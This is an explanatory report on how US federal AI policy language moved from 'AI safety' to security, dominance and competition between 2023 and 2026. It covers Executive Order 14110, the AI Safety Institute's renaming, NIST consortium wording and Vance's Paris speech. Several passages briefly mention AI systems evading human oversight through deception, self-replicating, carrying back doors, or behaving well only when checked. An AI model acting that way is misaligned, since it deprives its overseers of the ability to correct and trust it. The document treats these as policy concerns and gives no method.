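# How the US government moved from the language of AI safety to AI security and competitiveness

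## What did Washington mean by AI safety before 2025?

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against its makers' intentions. In 2023 and 2024 the US government under President Joe Biden put much of its AI policy under that heading. It collected safety promises from companies, issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and founded an AI Safety Institute. From January 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump largely dropped the phrase. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, officials spoke of security, dominance and a race with China, and in June 2025 the administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. The term "AI safety" had covered several things, and how much policy changed in substance depends on what they were.

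### One dangerous model, several words for it

Someone with no laboratory training might use a company's chatbot to learn how to make a dangerous virus. Nearly everyone would want to prevent this, but who should prevent it, and how, depends on whether one starts by calling it a problem of safety or of security.

From a safety perspective, a dangerous ability in a model is a product defect that the company should have found and blocked. The remedies are pre-deployment testing (testing a model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses before its release) and safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 the government based this work at the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce.

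Alignment is narrower and means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Those goals can conflict, as in the virus case, where a chatbot that helps the would-be attacker does what its user wants against its developer's wishes. Improving alignment requires research into how to train models and how to inspect their workings. Most of the people who can do this research work in companies and universities, while government agencies provide funding.

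Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic might qualify, and so might loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Such a system might start a pandemic without a human attacker. Biden's order gave no agency the job of preventing extinction, and people who feared extinction tended to ask for agreements between governments.

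"AI security" causes the most confusion because it has two meanings. In the technical sense, it means protecting AI from hostile actors who attack, steal or misuse it. For example, a thief might copy a chatbot's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and remove its refusals of harmful requests. The company's security staff, with help from the intelligence agencies, have to prevent this by restricting access to the stored weights and watching for disloyal insiders.

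In its wider sense, "AI safety" meant national security, and the focus was on the weapons AI might help people build rather than the model itself. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI might help people develop biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also directed the White House science office to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from companies that follow it. Such screening could stop an attacker even if a chatbot had given them perfect instructions.

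From the standpoint of competitiveness, the chatbot's knowledge of virology is an asset. It could help design vaccines, and a firm that holds the chatbot back for months of testing may lose customers to a foreign rival. The relevant agencies handle trade, visas, research funding and electricity, and the proposed remedy is to build faster and keep testing requirements light.

These readings overlap, since a good test of a model's biological knowledge serves both safety and national security. They differ when no enemy is involved. A medical system that errs, a hiring tool that discriminates and a model that deceives its own developers are all safety problems, but they are hard to call security problems.

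### From extinction to "safety, security, and trust"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement had no official standing and proposed no policy.

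Congress heard similar warnings. Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that loss of control could emerge within a few years, according to remarks compiled in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end was too large to ignore. Four senators, including Mitt Romney, wrote instead about foreign adversaries and terrorists who might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection gives a sense of the range of opinion but cannot show how common each view was.

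The White House used milder language in the voluntary commitments that Biden convened seven companies to announce on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments under three principles: safety, security and trust. Safety meant testing products before release, allowing outsiders to test them too, and publishing the results. Security meant protecting models from cyberattacks and insider threats and preventing misuse. Trust included labeling AI-generated images and sound, protecting privacy and children, and avoiding discrimination.

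In the promise on testing, "safety" covered a wide range of risks. Companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. They were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, had cyber capabilities, could control physical systems, could copy itself, or showed bias or discrimination.

The commitments had two large limits. They were voluntary, and those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, agreed in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calling them a valuable step that had to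 lead to regulation.

### Executive Order 14110

The binding step, though a limited one, came with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can reach private companies only through powers that existing law already provides. Order 14110 set out eight guiding principles, none of which mentions extinction. The first is that AI should be safe and secure, and the second is to promote innovation and competition so that the United States can lead. Four concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The last two cover the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

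The order does address loss of control, through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The order therefore put loss of control, the central worry of alignment researchers, in a national-security category alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

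The legal basis for the reporting duties was also a national security law, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets presidents direct industry for the national defence. The order invoked the Act and told Commerce to require developers of these models to report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication.

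Commerce could set the technical thresholds later, but until then the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, which reflects how seriously the drafters took the virus case. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with very fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

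The executive order's reporting section required companies to inform the Commerce Department, but gave the department no power to license a model or to stop a release after a bad test result. By the order's first anniversary, companies had sent in red-team results, training plans and details of their computing clusters, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department had also proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly.

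### The AI Safety Institute

Two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute. The announcement coincided with Vice President Kamala Harris's trip to Britain for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, provide environments where researchers could evaluate new risks, and work with similar institutes in allied countries. At the summit, the United States, China and 27 other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, as Wasil and Durgin quote it, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Official American texts of the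 period rarely came closer to the language of alignment research.

In July 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, described its work in a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024, transcript). The institute would test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), write guidance for developers and do research, with each informing the others. It was not a regulator. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and civil-society groups supported the work.

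The institute's first draft guidance on dangerous models, released that same month, offered developers seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for preventing deliberate misuse. Its main concerns were fake images, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Kelly also disputed the idea that safety meant slowing down, arguing that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and adoption drives innovation. But a company can win its customers' trust without dealing with rare and catastrophic risks that those customers never see. Kelly made a separate case for a government role, arguing that the stakes were high and that protecting national security and public safety is a core function of government.

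On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on evaluating the models' abilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding without legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that disliked the findings could release its model anyway. By the end of October the U.S. Department of Commerce reported one completed pre-deployment test.

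### Security and competition were already there

Washington already discussed AI in terms of security and rivalry before the new administration took office in January 2025. Part of what that administration changed was how much it emphasized those terms relative to safety.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its final report, published in March 2021, treated AI as a contest with China for which the United States was unprepared. In October 2022 the Commerce Department, which announced the safety institute a year later, restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The aim was to hold back China's military use of AI.

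Competition also influenced the debate in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. In Leach's reading, participants portrayed alternatives to the rules they favoured as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This is a critic's interpretation of the transcripts, but it places the patriotic argument against regulation before 2025.

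The fullest statement came on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Order 14110 had called for. The memorandum warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act with responsible speed. It told the intelligence agencies to identify weak points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt, declared the immigration of skilled AI workers a national security priority, and ordered officials to streamline permits for computing facilities and their power supply.

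The same memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Its first assignment was to test at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days and if companies cooperated, for abilities that might threaten national security. These covered offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the automated development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency and classified nuclear testing to the Department of Energy. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to draw up a joint plan for classified tests of biological and chemical threats.

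Yet the White House memorandum also asked that unclassified testing address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. It told defence and intelligence agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness, and proposed measuring American success by leadership in global norms as well as in technology. Order 14110 had gone further, pledging to promote principles of AI safety and security among other nations, "including our competitors".

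## How did official wording change during 2025?

Trump revoked Order 14110, which had "safe" in its title, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, according to notes to the US Code in the legal database Counsel Stack. Trump left in force until 23 July an order Biden had signed on 14 January about the infrastructure needed for American economic competitiveness in AI.

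### From "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to "dominance"

On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Biden's order had listed safety as its first principle. In Trump's order, which is about two pages long, the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order, which Trump had just revoked.

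The only demand Order 14179 makes of AI systems themselves is that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not define either term.

Most of the rest of Trump's order deals with undoing Biden's AI policies. Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify anything that conflicted with the dominance policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant exemptions where they could not do so immediately. The White House budget office got 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The advisers got 180 days to write an action plan.

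Under the order, agencies were to drop work if it stood in the way of dominance, not because it concerned safety, and national security was one purpose of that dominance. An official who wanted to keep testing whether models could help someone build biological weapons therefore had a good reason to call the work security instead of safety. This is an inference from the order's text, but it may help explain why the vocabulary changed faster than the work.

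### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance used the new language on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), noting that safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

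Vance said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States the preferred partner of other countries. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. The administration, he said, would keep AI's growth "pro-worker", because the technology would make people more productive and never replace them.

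Vance's most widely repeated line, which The Washington Times (2025) printed the same day, was that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. Many retellings leave out his qualification that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", which Hodges (2025) quotes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

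Security was a major theme of the speech. In an extract on the video site Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their militaries, surveil people, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He promised to block such efforts and safeguard American AI. The Biden administration had worried about theft and misuse too, but in 2023 it had also worried about systems that evade human control. The dangers Vance emphasized came from governments, either hostile ones abroad or friendly ones that regulated too much.

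### NIST rewrites its list of skills

A speech to foreign leaders shows what an administration wants others to hear. The paperwork for the safety institute's consortium of outside partners is in some ways better evidence of how official wording changed, because NIST issued the same kind of document before and after the change.

When NIST invited companies and universities to join, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), it asked for expertise in one or more of 17 areas. The list on its website in October 2026 has 11. NIST kept ten of the old entries, among them measurement, governance, testing, and the study of how models reach their outputs. It removed seven:

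- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- AI red teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methodologies, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it

The one new entry is "security vulnerabilities". (The current list also says "Super Intelligence" where the old one said "AI", because that has been the official term since September 2026.) It is odd that NIST dropped red teaming, since it is a standard way to find security vulnerabilities. Perhaps NIST thought the new entry covered it.

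NIST reportedly made the central cuts in March 2025, when it revised its agreement for consortium members to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The two public lists are almost three years apart, so they cannot confirm the month, but the timing is plausible. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote on 11 April for the regulatory news service MLex that the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners.

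NIST made a similar change in May 2026, when it took "safety" out of the consortium's name. In the announcement, quoted in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the agency wants to expand its measurement work "to encourage more extraordinary AI technological innovations". His sentence is a shortened version of one in NIST's 2023 notice, and it keeps only the last of the four purposes that the notice gave for the same expansion: to manage the broad risks of AI, to help protect "the public and our planet", to reduce market uncertainties and to encourage innovation.

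Consortium members must also use the new wording. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, allows them to make only one public statement about the consortium, that they are helping to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The 2023 notice has almost the same sentence, but with "trustworthy AI and its responsible use" instead of that phrase. Members must submit any opinion article about the work to NIST for clearance before publishing it.

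### "Winning the Race"

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January came out in July as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The title frames AI policy as a contest between nations, chiefly the United States and China, that one side will win. People who accept this framing will tend to favor speed and see testing requirements as a handicap, unless someone can show them that testing helps their country win. The plan did include provisions on research and evaluation, but the title presented them as part of the effort to win the race.

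Agencies soon adopted the plan's wording. According to FedScoop, the plan recommended that the NIST consortium develop measurement science to "promote the development of AI", and NIST cited that recommendation when it renamed the group. In 2023 the consortium's aim had been "safe and trustworthy AI".

On 23 July Trump also signed three AI orders, one of them to speed up permits for data centres. Another set up a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an archived copy of the order, states that American technologies, standards and "governance models" should spread worldwide to secure the country's "continued technological dominance". The order requires applicants to show how they will ensure "the security and cybersecurity" of their models, but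 not how they will ensure that the models are safe.

The third order, signed in July, was about "woke AI". Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, which it defined as including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and critical race theory. The order called these "an existential threat to reliable AI", applying to software reliability the kind of language that researchers and company heads had used two years earlier for the possible extinction of humanity. Trump said at the signing that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". "Fairness" was still a term of praise, but it meant something different from the "AI fairness" on NIST's old list. The White House also planned to revise the Biden-era federal guidelines for AI safety.

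### A Manhattan Project and a fight with the states

The language of a race was strongest in the executive order of 24 November 2025 that launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), opens by declaring the country "in a race for global technology dominance". It lists the Action Plan among the steps taken to win that race and calls for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project.

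The order's provisions are mostly practical. The department must combine its supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform, train scientific models on them, and create AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to test hypotheses and automate research. It must also identify at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields that include biotechnology and nuclear energy, and review which laboratories could use robots to run experiments directed by AI.

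The order includes a plan to let AI agents direct experiments in biotechnology. It addresses risks from outsiders by requiring vetting of users, protection of classified data, supply-chain security and cybersecurity standards. It does not specify what should happen if an agent makes a dangerous mistake or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. The closest provision is an instruction to review the "technical and operational standards" that robotic laboratories need. The department has its own laboratory safety rules, so the omission may not leave a gap in practice, but it does show which risks the drafters thought worth including.

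On 11 December Trump turned to state governments, which had kept passing AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". It then says that Trump had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". Vance had used the same verb in Paris, warning that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations.

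During 2025, officials dropped "AI safety" as the name of a field with its own institute and a say in how companies build and release models, but they kept using the word "safe". In Paris, Vance said that the internet should be a safe place and that stopping a predator from reaching a child was a proper aim. The December order directed the administration to work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* (2025), that standard would protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and keep communities safe.

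### The officials' case

Part of the case against "AI safety" was about free speech. Vance cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and, in his account, to police "so-called misinformation". He said protecting children was quite different from preventing adults from accessing opinions that a government considers misinformation. If "safety" covers false or offensive statements as well as weapons, a body that tests models for safety can end up judging opinions. American documents gave this worry some support. In the voluntary commitments of 2023, companies agreed to test for bias and biological weapons risks in the same exercise, and NIST listed AI fairness alongside AI safety.

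Still, the argument applies to only part of what Washington had called safety. Whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus is a factual question, and a European law on platforms is poor evidence about American tests for weapons risks. The administration had also objected to officials weighing the political content of AI, yet Trump's "woke AI" order has them do so under different criteria, though only for models the government buys.

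Vance also complained that rules favour large companies. He said restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and promised not to snuff out "the startups and the grad students". He gave the example of Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, saying that small firms must bear endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, so some block European users instead. His complaint has respectable theory behind it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work of the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, because they have more at stake than scattered consumers and so try harder to shape the rules. Senate hearings at which most of the witnesses came from the technology industry are the kind of setting Stigler had in mind.

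The complaint is a weak description of Order 14110, however. The order's main reporting duty applied only to models on a scale far beyond the reach of any graduate student and nearly all startups, although the lower threshold for models trained on biological data was closer to what small developers could build. Officials could not stop a release even when a model was above the threshold, so "paralyze" is a strong word for the order's effect. It fits better as a warning about what might have followed, since the White House had itself called the 2023 commitments a step towards binding obligations.

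Vance also thought the precautions were excessive. He said that conferences on new technology were often "too risk averse" and that the action plan would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The reasoning was that the worst harms were speculative, while the gains in medicine, industry and defence were close at hand. Carvão and colleagues describe the difficulty as a Collingridge dilemma, in which a government can steer a technology early on but does not yet know its effects, and by the time it knows them the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Officials can fairly reply that early rules may write mistaken guesses into law. But testing is the easiest way to learn about uncertain risks, so the dilemma gives no reason to stop collecting information, which was most of what the institute and the reporting rules did.

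Rivalry with China tied the other reasons together. If AI brings economic and military power, and China will not wait, then months of delay do harm that a safety assessment of a single model does not measure. Biden's officials had accepted much of this in their memorandum of October 2024, but they concluded that the government should both build faster and test more. A country can lose ground through a disaster as well as through delay, so accepting that there is a race does not settle how much testing is right. But Carvão and colleagues observe that when politicians present AI as a winner-takes-all race, doubt can look unpatriotic and cautious people are marginalized.

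### What researchers have measured

No published study has compared the government's AI documents from before and after January 2025 and counted the changes in wording. The closest published work measures related things.

The Senate hearings that Leach examined, about 15 hours of testimony, provide a rough baseline. Leach classified the witnesses to see who was present and who was missing, then looked for recurring stories about what AI is and what government should do about it. The patriotic argument against regulation was already circulating when Democrats held the Senate majority and the presidency. Leach's thematic analysis doesn't measure how often the argument came up, and language used in Senate hearings may not reflect the executive branch's.

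*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by people who run AI companies. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence. For instance, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind gets one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for utopian prediction. The labels are used to calculate two scores. The first subtracts the amount of material against the doctrine from the amount for it. The second measures how evenly the two are matched, which distinguishes essays that present both sides from one-sided ones.

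The executives' positions differed widely and moved further apart after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, while overall support for the doctrine rose. They often admitted a risk and then used it to introduce a further technical solution. If these findings are right, the mood among executives began to change about two years before the government's vocabulary did. This does not show that officials took their language from executives, since there are only fourteen texts and Pérez-Urbina declines to speculate about their effect on readers.

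Carvão and colleagues built a tool for comparing policy proposals. They sorted documents under five aims: antitrust (10 documents), civil and human rights (14), national security (19), "safety and security" (20) and industrial policy (28). They combined the views of policy experts with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and used the results to score how strongly a proposal emphasises each aim. The categories overlapped a good deal, which they treat as a finding in itself.

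The tool puts safety and security under one heading, which makes it awkward for tracking the 2025 change. A government that replaced every "safety" with "security" in the technical sense could get much the same score as before. The tool might better detect a move towards national security or industrial policy, which have their own headings, but the study compares proposals with one another and was not designed to date a shift.

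A hand count of words in three of Trump's orders is cruder but more relevant. It covers the body of each order, including section headings and office names, but not the title or signature. "Cybersecurity" has its own column and does not count as "security".

| Order | Date in 2025 | "safety" | "security" | of which "national security" | "cybersecurity" | "dominance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
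| 14179, Removing Barriers | 23 January | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AI exports | 23 July | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Genesis Mission | 24 November | 0 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The column of zeros is the clearest result. The rising counts for "security" probably don't reflect a trend, because the Genesis order is about three times as long as Order 14179 and also sets up a computing platform that has to be protected from intruders. Of the Genesis order's nine uses of the word, two are in the platform's name and four concern the protection of data, equipment and supply chains. One of the two uses in Order 14179 is in the national security adviser's job title.

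Three orders are also a small sample, chosen for convenience, and an order about exports might have barely mentioned safety under any president. A more serious problem is that word counts don't distinguish between different meanings of the same word. The Genesis order uses "alignment" once, for example, but it refers to the alignment of research topics with the administration's priorities.

An agency can drop the word "safety" and still continue the work. NIST's descriptions of the renamed consortium's six task groups never use the word, but NIST is restarting one of those groups, on chemical and biological security, from the old consortium. Another, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm, looks for ways to deal with misinformation from language models.

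## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed in June 2025?

Trump's January order on AI dominance did not settle the AI Safety Institute's future. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left on 5 February. In a farewell post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she called the institute's mission "vital to the future of AI innovation", much as she had argued under Biden.

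Two days later, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled institute staff's trips to the summit where Vance was to speak. The White House science office sent two of its own officials. The administration also cancelled trips for other people from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, so the cancellations are weak evidence of hostility to the institute in particular.

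The threat of dismissals was more serious. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about a seventh of its workforce, and that this would gut the institute. The cuts were part of a government-wide drive, led by Elon Musk, to dismiss probationary employees, who are new to their posts and easy to fire. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) left open whether the administration objected to their work or found them easiest to fire.

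The large cut did not happen as reported. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Axios said the institute was spared because of pressure from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise. Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement with the institute under Biden, which neither had announced.

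The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also given the institute's supporters some hope. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). He wanted a "light-touch model" like the one NIST used in cybersecurity, with American standards that the rest of the world would follow.

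### A draft name with "safety" in it

Some members of Congress from both parties had backed a bill to rename the institute before the administration removed "safety" from its name. In February 2025 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he would reintroduce legislation to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

The administration at first seemed ready to keep "safety" in the institute's name. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported the plan, citing two people familiar with the matter. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

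On 3 June Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His statement does not explain why the name changed from the draft. If Axios's sources were right, some officials in late May still thought a Trump administration body could have both "safety" and "leadership" in its name, so Trump's January order had not made the final name inevitable.

Lutnick could make the change without Congress because no statute had established the institute. A House committee did not advance Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law until June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November 2026 the centre had another new name (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

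### The two mandates compared

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mandate in six bullet points. Its body text uses "safety" only once, in the institute's old name.

The old mandate was spread over several documents, mainly the founding announcement of November 2023, the institute's strategic vision of May 2024 and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. The strategic vision rested on two principles, which NIST summarised as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science".

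| Task | Institute, to January 2025 | Centre, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, and extended to outside evaluators | Kept |
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems, plus help with industry's voluntary standards | Reworded |
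| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Unclassified tests, including before release | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Work with other agencies | Joint planning of classified tests | Joint methods and tests with a longer list of agencies | Kept |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour | Tests assigned in October 2024 | No mention | Dropped |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Part of testing where appropriate | No mention | Dropped |
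| Authenticating AI-generated content | Development of standards | No mention | Dropped |
| Science of AI safety | Central mission | No mention | Dropped |
| Allied countries' institutes | Joint work | No mention | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | No stated task | Assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition | Added |
| "Malign foreign influence" | No stated task | Look for it, and for hidden flaws, in adversaries' systems | Added |
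| Foreign regulation | No stated task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules | Added |
| International standards | Work with partners on common standards | Ensure "U.S. dominance" | Reworded |

"Dropped" here means only that the June text doesn't mention a task. That text is a short press release, and its list of risks begins with "such as", so the centre could still test for others. But officials will find it easier to justify spending on tasks that the secretary has named.

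The virus case from the start of this report fits both mandates. Under either, government scientists could ask a company for access to its chatbot and test how far it would help someone make a pathogen, and the company could refuse. The June text does not specify testing before a model's release, which had been the main point of the 2024 agreements.

The word "demonstrable" matters because it favors risks that testers can already measure. They can test whether a model finds software flaws or answers questions about virology, and show a company the result. Choosing work this way is sensible for a small body. Loss of control is harder to measure, because a test has to distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when someone is checking. Researchers first have to invent such tests. The old institute's mission of advancing the science of AI safety gave them a reason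 to try, and the new mandate has no equivalent.

The centre must look for back doors "and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. A back door is a hidden feature that makes a system act differently when it meets a certain trigger. This instruction doesn't cover American models, although they could also deceive their developers without foreign tampering. The announcement promises only in general terms to identify "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems developed in the United States as well as abroad.

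The international role changed most. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, when it published the strategic vision in May 2024, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, wanted societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. A year later, the aim was to dominate AI standards and resist other governments' rules. Commercial interests had also been part of the earlier diplomacy. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute had talked to allies about a level playing field for companies operating globally.

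Some of the additions closely resemble a proposal from OpenAI. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, the company's vice-president of global affairs, sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. They included "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies (Lehane, 2025). The institute would compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The June mandate includes both tasks in similar words.

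That does not prove that Commerce copied them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a strong model, R1, which Lehane discusses at length in his letter, and officials could have reached the same worries on their own. The institute was also already industry's main contact for testing. OpenAI did not get everything it wanted, either. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models. The June announcement includes no such exchange, and Lehane acknowledged in his letter that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

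### "Under the guise of national security"

The only quotation in the announcement is from Lutnick, who complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then promised in the next sentence that the centre would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former IBM executive, called this "somewhat contradictory language" the following day in *From safety to secure innovation*.

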